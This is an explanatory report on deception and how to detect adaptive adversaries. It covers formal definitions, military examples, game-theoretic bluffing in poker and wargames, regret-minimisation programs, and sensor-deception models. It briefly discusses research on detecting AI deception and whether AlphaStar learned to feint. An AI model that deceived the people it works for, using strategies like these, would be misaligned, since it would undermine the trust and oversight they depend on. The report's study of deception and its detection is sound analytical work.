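# Deception in AI research and the detection of adversaries who adapt

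## What deception is and what a detector has to infer

Deception in conflict is acting so that an opponent forms or keeps a false belief, because that belief serves the deceiver. Soldiers have practised it for as long as people have written about war. Philosophers have argued over its definition, game theorists have worked out when it benefits the deceiver, and computer scientists now build programs that deceive and others meant to detect deception. In this report, a detector is any person, rule or program that judges whether an opponent is deceiving or what the opponent really intends.

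William Reese described this case in Daniel, Herbig and colleagues' *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), a research report for the CIA. A stronger army, Green, is advancing on a weaker one, Purple, and can come through only two valleys, Eastside and Westside. Purple's commander can stop the attack only by massing his troops in the right valley. If he splits them, he faces almost certain defeat, and if he picks the wrong valley, Green will rout him. His reconnaissance aircraft photograph tanks massing on Eastside. Green usually leads its attacks with armour, so the photographs suggest an attack through Eastside. But Green's commander knows about the flights, so the tanks may be dummies, with the real ones camouflaged on Westside.

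### A definition by belief and intention

An exact definition comes from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, a paper that builds on the philosophical literature and expresses it in a mathematical model of cause and effect between players. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ when three conditions hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
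2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are hard to define for a machine, so Ward and colleagues define both by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true, and would have acted differently if it had known φ to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have done something else if the effect had already been in place.

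Their worked example is a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. In one stable outcome, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending, but if it retreated honestly, it would be attacked and earn only 1.

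Defending is deception when the signaller is weak. The target has a false belief, because it holds back exactly as it would from a signaller it knew to be strong, and it would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to prevent the attack, since a weak signaller would retreat if the target never attacked anyone. And because the signaller defends whether it is weak or strong, its behaviour gives no sign that it believes it is strong.

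The target in this game knows that nine in ten signallers are strong, and its best policy is to leave defenders alone, but the weak signaller still deceives it. A detector can therefore have perfectly accurate probability estimates and still be wrong when a signaller is deceptive.

Intention is harder to infer than belief because it depends on what S would have done in circumstances that never arose, and a detector can observe only what S did. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify either beliefs or intentions. Surface signs don't easily solve this problem, at least in people. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) reports a fairly strong consensus that methods based on cues such as fleeting facial expressions detect deception only slightly better than chance.

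One practical reason to include T's decision in the definition is that a false belief alone can hurt the deceiver, as it did the British in Abyssinia during the Second World War. As the marine officer John LeHockey retells it in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989), General Wavell wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south, so that they would pull troops away from the north. The Italians did expect it, but they drew back in the south and sent their spare troops north, where the British meant to attack. Daniel and colleagues would count this as success at only the first of a deceiver's three aims, which are to shape the target's beliefs, to influence what the target does, and to profit from it.

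### Concealment, lies, errors and dice

Concealment means withholding true information without supplying anything false. Every deceiver conceals something, but a commander can keep a secret without deceiving anybody. Green's camouflage on Westside is a borderline case. The nets withhold a fact by keeping tanks out of sight, but Reese also lists the absence of tracks among the signals that Green's planners must produce, because Purple's photo-interpreters will see an empty hillside and report that no tanks are there. If Purple acts on that report and leaves Westside open, Green has deceived Purple as well as hidden its tanks.

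A lie, in the narrow sense, is an untrue statement, and it deceives only if someone believes it. People can also deceive without lying. In 1914 General Otto von Emmich attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège with about 20,000 troops drawn from five different corps. Belgian intelligence concluded from its prisoners that all five corps were present, which would have meant about 150,000 men, and the Belgians withdrew their infantry screen. Every prisoner may have told the truth. Whether Emmich deceived the Belgians depends on whether he mixed his units for that purpose or just took the troops he had. Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, criticises earlier military definitions for tying deception too closely to falsehood, which leaves out omission and the selective use of truth.

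Error also differs from deception. Ward and colleagues imagine a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 percent of the time. The umpire mistakenly believes a ball was in and calls it in. The player ends up with a false belief that the umpire meant to produce, but this is not deception, because the umpire believed the call. They also imagine one submarine sending another the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel. The message arrives garbled, and the receiver forms a false belief that the sender never intended.

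Definitions of deception differ on whether unpredictability counts. Suppose Green tosses a coin to choose a valley and hides the result. Purple is uncertain but believes nothing false, so Green has not deceived Purple under Ward and colleagues' definition. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) adopts a broader definition from the philosopher James Mahon, under which preventing someone from acquiring a true belief is also deception. This definition includes moving target defence, in which a network keeps changing its configuration so that an attacker's reconnaissance becomes outdated. It also includes adding noise to data and mixing up message routes so that nobody can trace them.

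The browser extension TrackMeNot shows how hard it can be to separate deceiving someone from keeping them ignorant. It sends random search queries so that search engines cannot profile the user. A tracking company that takes the fake queries for real interests holds a false belief, while one that knows about the extension and gives up on the profile just doesn't know what the user's interests are. For AI, Sarkadi prefers a narrower definition, in which the deceiver intends the target to believe something the deceiver thinks is untrue, and regards the broad definition as closer to a list of methods. The narrower definition also suits a detector better, because an opponent who is only being random has no false story to expose, and looking for one wastes effort.

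### Hiding the real and showing the false

The most widely used classification of methods comes from Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, who divided them into three ways of hiding the real and three ways of showing the false. The U.S. Naval Institute article illustrates all six.

To hide something, a deceiver can mask it, repackage it or dazzle the observer. Masking makes the thing invisible or blends it into its surroundings, as Green's nets do. Repackaging makes it look like something else. Navies have disguised warships as freighters, and in the First World War "mystery ships" even let submarines torpedo them, then uncovered their guns when the submarines surfaced. Dazzling leaves the thing detectable but confuses the observer, for example by flooding an enemy's listening posts with more traffic than they can sort.

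The ways of showing the false are mimicking, inventing and decoying. In Vietnam, American F-4 fighters mimicked the electronic appearance of slower F-105 bombers on a routine mission. When North Vietnamese MiGs came up to attack, the F-4s shot down seven in twelve minutes. Inventing presents something that does not exist, as with rubber tanks or the fictitious army the Allies stationed opposite Calais before the Normandy landings. Decoying draws attention elsewhere, often with real forces. A carrier group might launch an air strike to distract from a landing further along the coast. A feint, a real but secondary action meant to draw defences away from the main one, is a form of decoying.

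Whaley also thought masking was the most effective way to hide, with repackaging as the fallback and dazzling as a last resort. He ranked mimicking above inventing, and inventing above decoying. LeHockey presents this ranking as a hypothesis, and it should be treated as no more than that. Pappa and Dirie (2025) still use the categories as the starting point for designing deceptions in computer security. The weakness of the categories, as Monroe notes, is that they leave out the psychology that makes a target fall for a deception.

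A real plan usually combines several methods. Green needs to mask on Westside and invent on Eastside, and a failure at either can give away the other.

### Confused or confidently wrong

Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, in their chapter of the Daniel and colleagues report, sort deceptions by their effect on the target. Some increase the target's uncertainty by presenting several plausible stories, so that it either waits for better information or spreads its forces to cover every possibility. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies threatened other places around the Mediterranean and staged two postponements of fictitious invasions, which left the Germans unsure of the place and the date.

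Other deceptions mislead the target, reducing its uncertainty by making one wrong answer look very attractive. Germany's preparations to attack the Soviet Union in 1941 were far too large to hide, so the Germans passed them off as an exercise connected with invading Britain. They also exploited Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Stalin ended up "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong," as Whaley described it.

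Misleading a target helps the deceiver more than confusing it does, because a target that is confident in the wrong conclusion leaves the real point of attack exposed. Misleading is also harder. Prudent commanders hold some resources back for other contingencies, so Daniel and Herbig treat the two effects as ends of a scale. They observe that an attempt to mislead often ends up only confusing the target when the target resists or delays its decision.

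Purple can tell when he is confused, because his reports conflict and his staff argue. When he is misled, his reports are consistent and his plan is clear, so he cannot treat his own confidence as evidence that nobody is fooling him. Confusing an enemy can still involve deception in Ward and colleagues' sense, though about smaller matters. A commander who keeps a division on the wrong coast because of an invented invasion force believes something false about that force, even if he never decides where the main attack will come.

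### The adaptive adversary

Reese turned the two valleys into a game. A successful ordinary defence is worth 1 to Purple. Reese estimated from historical data that surprise might be worth about three to five times as much. If it is worth three times as much, Purple's payoffs are as follows.

| | Tanks are real: attack comes on Eastside | Tanks are dummies: attack comes on Westside |
|---|---|---|
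| **Purple believes the photographs and defends Eastside** | +1 | −3 |
| **Purple disbelieves them and sets an ambush on Westside** | −3 | +3 |

Green's payoffs are Purple's with the signs reversed, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that has the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If Purple always believes photographs, Green's best response is always to use dummies, and Purple loses 3 each time. If Purple never believes them, Green's best response is to mass real tanks in plain view, and Purple again loses 3.

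Purple does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Purple believes with probability *q*. His average payoff is *q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 3, against real tanks and −3*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 6*q*, against dummies. The two are equal when *q* is 0.6, and Purple then loses 0.6 on average whatever Green does. By the same calculation, Green's best mix is real tanks 60 percent of the time and dummies 40 percent. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If Purple could rule out deception, he would get +1, so the possibility of dummies lowers his average payoff by 1.6 per encounter.

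Suppose Purple has to announce his strategy in advance and stick to it. His best mixed strategy is then called the leader strategy, or Stackelberg leader strategy. In a zero-sum game it is the cautious strategy just calculated, so Purple could publish his 60 percent without losing anything. In other games the leader strategy can differ from what a player does at equilibrium. Pawlick and colleagues note that models of computer security often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers study the defences before they move. The deception bonus is what a player gains, beyond what the leader strategy would give, by misleading an opponent that learns.

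Keeping to 60 percent is safe, but Purple still gets −0.6 even when the Green commander plays badly. To profit from bad play, Purple would have to abandon the 60 percent, and whether he should depends on what sort of opponent he faces.

If Purple faces a fixed opponent, one that follows the same rule whatever he does, he should learn the rule and exploit it. If Green's army always masses its tanks where it will attack, believing the photographs earns +1 every time. Purple can also learn how a random process behaves. If poor film, rather than deception, makes his photographs point to the wrong valley one time in five, believing them earns 0.2 on average, and relying on them won't make the film worse.

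An adaptive adversary changes its behaviour in response to how others observe, predict or counter it. Once such an opponent notices that Purple always believes photographs, the payoff drops to −3. This is why Reese warns against treating an opponent's choices as chance events with fixed probabilities. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) similarly adopts a definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Green's commander is an agent under this definition, unlike a noisy radio channel.

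Green gains more from adapting the better it can observe Purple. Suppose Green can watch Purple's preparations and call off a trick that is about to be ambushed. Reese represents this by cutting the payoff for a successful ambush from +3 to +1. Green then uses dummies half the time, and Purple's average loss grows from 0.6 to 1.

Purple can also wait, an option Reese models with a single number, the probability that the situation becomes clear in time to act. Below one half, waiting is not worth it. Above one half, Purple should mostly wait and sometimes believe the photographs, and beyond about two thirds the game favours him. As the probability rises further, Purple should wait somewhat less, because timely discovery makes dummies so risky that Green rarely uses them. At a probability of 0.9, Green uses them only about 7 percent of the time. This assumes that both sides know the probability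 and agree on the payoffs, which real commanders hardly ever do. Reese suspected that the habit of waiting in ambiguous situations explains a good deal of deception's success, and a commander who overestimates his chance of finding out in time would wait too long.

### Revising a belief

The payoffs also fix how sure Purple has to be. Believing the photographs is the better choice only if the chance that the tanks are real exceeds 60 percent. At equilibrium it is exactly 60 percent, so the photographs alone leave him with nothing to choose between. More evidence would help, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for using it. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

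posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the new evidence. They often start from a base rate, which is how common something is, leaving aside any evidence about the case at hand. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false.

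Purple starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 3 to 2, that the tanks are real. Suppose his aircraft also carries an infrared camera that Green's planners have overlooked, and it picks up engine heat on Eastside. Suppose too that the camera detects heat 90 percent of the time when the tanks are real and 30 percent of the time when they are dummies, perhaps because trucks are parked nearby. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the odds rise to 9 to 2, a probability of about 82 percent. Defending Eastside now earns 0.27 on average instead of losing 0.6.

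That gain depends entirely on the 30 percent figure, which holds only while Green doesn't know about the camera. Reese calls such a source an unappreciated channel. If Green finds out and puts heaters in the dummies, the 30 percent rises to 90, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the infrared picture no longer provides any evidence. If Purple faced a random process, it could measure these probabilities once and keep using them, but against an adaptive adversary they depend on what the adversary knows about the detector.

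### Three tasks

Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, divide the problem into three tasks. The first is to recognise the opponent's intent and probable plans, which for Purple means working out which valley Green is aiming for. The second is to discover deception, which here means finding out whether the tanks are real and what is under the trees on Westside. The third is to form a strategy that allows for the opponent's countermoves. The paper draws on CADET, a battle-planning program that did not reason about deception, and on RAID, a US defence research programme intended to do so.

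One approach they describe for discovering deception is to ask which hypothesis would benefit the enemy most if one's own side accepted it, because a deceiver plants the beliefs that serve it. The answer alone cannot establish that the enemy is deceiving. Green would want Purple to expect an attack on Eastside if it planned to attack Westside, but Green may also really be attacking Eastside.

Kott and Ownby argue that game theory covers only part of this work, which also needs AI planning, machine learning and models of how people think. One reason is that doctrine, culture or error can make a real enemy's most likely action very different from its theoretically best one. The tasks are also hard to do separately, because Green's gain from dummy tanks depends on how readily Purple believes in tanks, and how strongly a photograph of tanks suggests that they are real depends on how often Green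 uses dummies.

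## How often a rational opponent bluffs

A bluff is a move that normally signals strength but is made from a weak position. Green's dummy tanks are a bluff, and the reasoning that set their rate at 40 percent also gives a bluffing rate in poker. The theory of bluffing is most exact in poker, because the stakes are sums of money that both players can count and mathematicians have studied the game since the 1930s.

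### The rate that leaves the opponent indifferent

Suppose two players have reached the last round of betting with P dollars in the pot. The bettor holds a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only he knows which. He can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet b dollars. If he bets, the caller can fold, which gives him the pot, or call by also putting in b dollars. The bettor always bets his winning hands, since checking them can't earn him more.

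Let *x* be the share of his bets that are bluffs. When she calls, she wins P + b if he is bluffing and loses b if he is not, so calling earns her on average

*x*(P + b) − (1 − *x*)b

Folding earns nothing from this point on. Calling and folding are equally good when *x* = b/(P + 2b). If he bluffs more than that, she should always call, and if he bluffs less, she should always fold.

Her calling rate comes from the same argument with the roles reversed. A bluff wins P when she folds and loses b when she calls. If she calls with frequency *c*, a bluff earns (1 − *c*)P − *c*b, which is zero when *c* = P/(P + b). If she called less often than this, he would do best to bluff with every losing hand.

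| Size of the bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Larger bets allow more bluffs because calling them is more expensive, but the share never reaches one half.

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, give the bluffing rate as a fraction of losing hands, which depends on how often the bettor is dealt a winner. With a $2 pot, a $2 bet and a winning hand one time in four, he should bluff with one losing hand in six. If he is dealt a winner at least two thirds of the time, he can bet every hand, and his opponent should always fold.

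When he bluffs at the right rate, the bluffs themselves earn no more than checking would. He gains because they lead her to call some of his good hands. If he never bluffed, she would fold whenever he bet. Because he does bluff, she calls half his bets, and he wins another $2 each time she calls and he has the winning hand. This adds an average of 25 cents per hand dealt.

Bluffing is more common early in a hand that has several rounds of betting. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a version with two rounds of pot-sized bets, and in their solution five in nine first bets are bluffs. If the opponent calls, the bettor abandons three fifths of those bluffs, so one in three second bets is a bluff, as before. The bettor can bluff more often in the first round because the opponent may face a second, larger bet after calling, which makes calling less attractive. An observer who recorded only first bets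 could easily conclude, wrongly, that this player bluffs too much.

### Kuhn's three-card poker

Real players usually hold middling hands and don't know whether they are winning. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) solves a game that has this feature and is small enough to work through on paper. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one unit and draws a card. The first player either passes or bets one unit. If he bets, the second player calls or folds. If he passes, she either passes too, and the higher card wins, or bets, and he calls or folds.

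Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with a 1 or fold a 3. Betting a 2 is pointless, because only a 3 would call it. That leaves the second player two decisions, and she has exactly one equilibrium strategy:

- After a pass, she bluffs with a 1 one third of the time.
- After a bet, she calls with a 2 one third of the time.

The first player has many equilibrium strategies. He can bet a 3 at the start with any probability *g* from 0 to 1, as long as he bluffs with a 1 with probability *g*/3 and calls with a 2 with probability (1 + *g*)/3.

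These numbers follow from the formulas for the simpler game. The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so one bet in four should be a bluff, and a bluffer should expect a call two thirds of the time. The first player bets his 1s a third as often as his 3s, so one in four of his bets is a bluff whatever *g* is. When he bluffs, the second player is equally likely to hold a 3, with which she always calls, or a 2, with which she calls one third of the time, so she calls two thirds of the time overall. As *g* rises, he bets more of his 3s and holds fewer of them when he passes, so he has to call more often with his 2s to keep her from bluffing him too easily.

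Every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, so it is enough to check the easiest one, where *g* is 0. He then always passes at first and calls with a 2 one third of the time.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 |

The results of the six equally likely deals add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. Kuhn thought this was plausibly because the first player has to take the initiative.

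A first player who uses this equilibrium never bluffs, but he passes with a 3, which Kuhn calls underbidding, to hide his strength in the hope that the second player will bet. So a rational player may never bluff with a bad card, or may bluff with it up to a third of the time.

The rates also depend on what the opponent might hold. Kuhn found that neither player needs to bluff at all in his game when the bet is twice the ante, and so equal to the pot, although the simple formula suggests that one bet in three should be a bluff. A player who bluffs with a 1 faces an opponent with a 3 half the time, and the calls from those opponents alone make bluffing unprofitable.

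### What a detector can learn from the bets

A player who faces a pot-sized bet from an equilibrium opponent knows that it is a bluff with probability one third. At that probability, calling and folding earn the same on average, and the opponent bets the same amount with strong hands and with bluffs. The player therefore cannot profit by trying to pick out individual bluffs from the bet.

She can do better only with evidence from outside the betting. Ferguson and Ferguson mention hesitations, nervousness and other "tells", which a player shows without knowing it and so cannot allow for in his strategy. Like Purple's infrared camera, a tell stops being useful once the opponent finds out about it.

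Without such evidence, she can exploit only a wrong bluffing frequency, and detecting one takes many observations. Suppose she wants to distinguish a player who bluffs on half his pot-sized bets from one who bluffs on the correct third. She accepts a 5 percent chance of accusing a player who bluffs correctly and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the over-bluffer. By the standard approximation, she needs to see the cards behind about 52 bets. If she calls half the time and sees his cards only when she calls, he has to bet about 104 times. Catching a player who bluffs on 40 percent of these bets takes about 320 revealed bets.

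Counting bluffs is still much quicker than tracking winnings. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues calculate in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that a player with an edge of one hundredth of a small bet per hand would need over a million hands to be 95 percent certain of finishing ahead.

These sample sizes are also valid only if the opponent's bluffing rate stays constant, and an adaptive adversary can change it at any point. A general may also fight the same enemy only a few times.

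### How a program finds the right frequencies

Nobody can solve full-sized poker by hand as Kuhn solved his game. Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced. A program plays against itself, tracks how much more it would have gained from other actions (its "regret"), and shifts towards the actions with higher regret.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) begins with rock-paper-scissors. If you play rock and your opponent plays paper, you lose $1. Paper would have tied, so your regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won $1, so your regret for not playing it is 2. In the next game you choose moves in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If you then play scissors and lose to rock, your total regrets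 from both games are 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so your next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

Poker has many decisions in sequence, so the program keeps separate totals for each information set, meaning all the situations that look the same to the player who has to act. "I hold a 2 and my opponent has bet" is one information set in Kuhn's game, and it covers the case where the opponent has a 1 and the case where the opponent has a 3. The program then repeats these steps:

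1. It starts with all actions equally likely at every information set.
2. For each action, it works out how much more or less that action would earn than the current strategy does, supposing the player had deliberately steered the game to that point.
3. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves would lead there. The result is the counterfactual regret.
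4. It adds this to the running total for that action. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if none is positive.
5. At the end it returns the average of all the strategies it used, giving more weight to rounds in which the player's own moves made that information set more likely.

In round one of Kuhn's game, everybody acts at random. A first player with a 1 would lose half a unit on average by bluffing and 1.25 by passing, partly because he would sometimes pass and then call a bet with a card that cannot win. He therefore bluffs every time in round two. But the second player has switched to calling with every 2, because half the bets in round one were bluffs. The first player now loses 2 units by bluffing and 1 by passing. His totals after two rounds favour passing by 5 to 3, so in round three he bluffs three times in eight.

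These swings continue, but the averages settle down, so the program returns the average strategy rather than the latest one. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knew the method could repeat the calculations, predict the bias in the next move and exploit it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the program can reduce regret at each set independently. The guaranteed limit on average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below some small amount, neither could gain more than twice that amount by abandoning their average strategy.

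The usual measure of how far a strategy is from equilibrium is its exploitability, the amount that a perfect opponent would win against it. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) put the exploitability of purely random play in Kuhn poker at about 0.46 units a hand in *BluffJAX*, a collection of bluffing games for training AI. For two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, Zinkevich and colleagues reduced their strategy's exploitability to about two thousandths of a small bet after two billion rounds. That figure applies to a simplified game in which they grouped similar hands, cutting nearly 10^18 game states to about 1.6 × 10^12. An opponent who found distinctions that the grouping ignored might have won more.

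### Why the past matters

A chess player can find the best move by looking only at the current position. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails when information is hidden. The value of a move depends on what the opponent holds, and the evidence for that is the opponent's earlier moves. To interpret them, a player has to know what the opponent would have done with other holdings.

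In Kuhn's game, a second player who holds a 2 and faces a bet can't tell from the bet alone whether to call, because that depends on the first player's strategy. She should call if he bets every 1 and every 3, since half his bets are then bluffs, but fold if he bets only 3s. How often a player should call also depends on his own betting strategy. A first player with a 2 who passes and then faces a bet should call one third of the time if he never bets his 3s at the start, but two thirds of the time if he always does.

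### From poker to Stratego

In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, running a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Their program, Cepheus, would lose less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game to a perfect opponent. In 2017 Libratus beat champion players at the version where players choose their own bet sizes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it used aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not then part of top-level play. A player can bluff more often with an overbet than with a smaller bet and still leave the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. Pluribus then reached expert level against five opponents at once.

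Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, was harder than poker. A player learns the rank of an opponent's piece only when that piece fights. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, but Stratego has more than 10^33 arrangements. The methods that worked best in poker reason about all the hidden possibilities together, so they need more computation as the number of possibilities grows. DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) took years of work and millions of dollars' worth of computation, and the best humans remained ahead.

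Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learns by playing against itself, making large changes to its strategy early on and small, carefully damped ones later, because self-play with hidden information otherwise tends to cycle through the same strategies. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates its options against them and adjusts its choice. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The same techniques produced a program that beat three two-time world champions at Barrage, a faster variant with 8 pieces a side that demands more bluffing.

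Self-play has since worked in Generals.io, a faster online strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Language models also play bluffing games, though their bluffs are mostly verbal.

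### Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

Writers on AI deception often repeat that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, learned to feint. StarCraft players see only what their own units can see, so a player can feint by sending troops towards one base to draw defenders away from another.

The original paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019), does not support the claim. It never mentions feints, bluffing or deception. It reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players and describes how AlphaStar trained. A program can win at that level through good economic management and precise control of its units, without any attempt to mislead.

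AlphaStar may still have feinted. DeepMind released replays of its online games, and someone could search them for attacks that drew defenders away from the main attack. But a replay of troops advancing and then retreating would fit a failed attack equally well. Evidence of a feint would have to show that AlphaStar made the move because of its effect on the defenders. One test would be to replay the position with the advance hidden from the opponent and see whether AlphaStar still advanced.

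### Safe play and exploitation

Equilibrium play in poker, like Purple's 60 percent, is safe without knowing anything about the opponent but profits little from the opponent's mistakes. In the example with a $2 pot, a $2 bet and a winning hand one time in four, the caller's average earnings per hand, after her $1 ante, are as follows.

| | Bettor never bluffs | Bluffs with 1/6 of losing hands (correct) | Bluffs with 1/3 of losing hands | Always bluffs |
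|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She calls half the time** | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| **She always calls** | $0 | $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| **She always folds** | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0 | −$1.00 |

If she calls half the time, she earns 25 cents against any opponent, however badly he plays. Against a bettor who bluffs with a third of his losing hands, which makes half his bets bluffs, she could double her earnings by always calling. But if he notices and stops bluffing while she still calls every bet, she earns nothing. She can compromise by calling 60 percent of the time, which earns 5 cents more than calling half the time against the over-bluffer and 5 cents less against a player who never bluffs. A clever opponent might bluff too often on purpose until she started calling every bet, and then bet only his winning hands.

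A player can profit from some of an opponent's mistakes without taking any risk. Ferguson and Ferguson describe an unpublished result by Cutler about a bettor who is allowed to bet the whole pot but bets only half. The caller can safely call between two thirds of the time and every time, and if her rate is strictly between those limits, she gains whether he has a strong hand or is bluffing. She takes no risk because she sees the size of the bet before she decides, whereas she can learn how often he bluffs only from past hands.

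Kuhn's first player can also exploit some errors safely, because he has many equilibrium strategies to choose from. If his opponent sometimes calls with a 1, he should bet every 3. If she tends to bet her 2s after a pass, he should pass with his 3s so that she bets. Both strategies still guarantee him the usual −1/18 against a perfect opponent. Neller and Lanctot write that finding the equilibrium strategy that best exploits an opponent's errors is, in general, an open problem.

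In games too large to solve, a program can only approximate safe play, so researchers have to test how exploitable it is. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar against "exploiters", programs meant to find weaknesses in the main ones. But AlphaStar's online opponents didn't know who they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure whether people could exploit it in repeated play. Ataraxos had a better test, because Niemeijer knew that its strategy would not change, had three weeks to look for flaws and was paid for each win. He still won only one game in twenty. This is good evidence that the strategy is hard for a human to exploit, although other researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs by training opponents specifically to attack them.

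The guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games. With three players, it can fail even at equilibrium. In three-player Kuhn poker, one player can choose among equilibrium strategies that give that player the same result but shift winnings between the other two.

Outside games, the main difficulty is knowing the payoffs and probabilities. The bluffing rate in poker depends on the pot, the bet and the chance of a strong hand. Ferguson and Ferguson write that even at a card table it would be "truly remarkable" for both players to arrive at the same estimate of that chance. If surprise were worth five times as much as an ordinary defence instead of three times, Purple's safe rate would rise from 60 to 62.5 percent.

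## How far to trust signals an opponent can fake

A poker player controls exactly what his opponent learns about his hand from a bet. An army under aerial reconnaissance has less control, because however many dummies it puts in the open, a camera may still pick up something under the camouflage nets. A sensor that the enemy can partly manipulate can still be useful, depending on how far he can manipulate it.

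### Three units, two targets

*Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) introduced a game that formalizes the question, and Hespanha solves it in a later chapter, *Application and Value of Deception*. A defender divides three air-defence units between two equally valuable targets, and an attacker strikes one of them. The attacker's loss is 0 if the target is undefended, c1 if it has one unit, c2 if it has two and 1 if it has all three. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker tries to minimize this loss and the defender tries to maximize it.

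Suppose c1 is 0.5 and c2 is 0.8. If the attacker knows nothing, it can only pick a target at random. The defender's best choice is then to put two units at one target and one at the other, so that the attacker loses 0.65 on average. If the defender put all three at one target, the average loss would be only 0.5.

Now suppose the attacker can look before it strikes, and the defender can leave one unit uncamouflaged. Hespanha sorts the attacker's main policies into three kinds:

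- A blind attacker ignores what it sees.
- A naive attacker avoids the target where it has detected a unit.
- A counter-deception attacker strikes the target where it has detected a unit, on the theory that the defender is advertising its weaker side.

If the attacker detects nothing, or detects units at both targets, it picks at random.

When the attacker sees a unit only if the defender chooses to show it, looking does not help the attacker. The defender can show nothing, or show a unit at the stronger target half the time and at the weaker one half the time. Either way, the attacker loses 0.65 whatever it does.

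Real sensors miss things in the open and sometimes find things under camouflage. Hespanha writes χ(n, s) for the probability that the attacker detects something at a target with n units, of which s are in the open. Suppose χ(1,0) = 0.2 for a single hidden unit, χ(2,0) = 0.3 for a hidden pair, and χ(1,1) = 0.8 for a single unit in the open.

If the defender always hides everything, detections are a little more common at the stronger target, and a naive attacker benefits slightly. To deceive the attacker, the defender hides the pair and shows the single unit. If it does this a fraction *d* of the time, the attacker detects something at the weaker target with probability

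0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8*d*

This equals 0.3, the rate at the stronger target, when *d* is one sixth. A detection is then equally likely at either target, so it is no evidence of which is weaker. The attacker's average costs are as follows.

| Attacker's policy | Defender never deceives | Deceives one time in six | Always deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Naive** | 0.635 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
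| **Counter-deception** | 0.665 | 0.65 | 0.575 |

At equilibrium, the defender deceives one time in six. It has no reason to deceive more often, since a counter-deception attacker would exploit that. Because the attacker can't tell when the defender is deceiving, the sensor doesn't help, and the attacker's expected loss is 0.65, the same as with no sensor.

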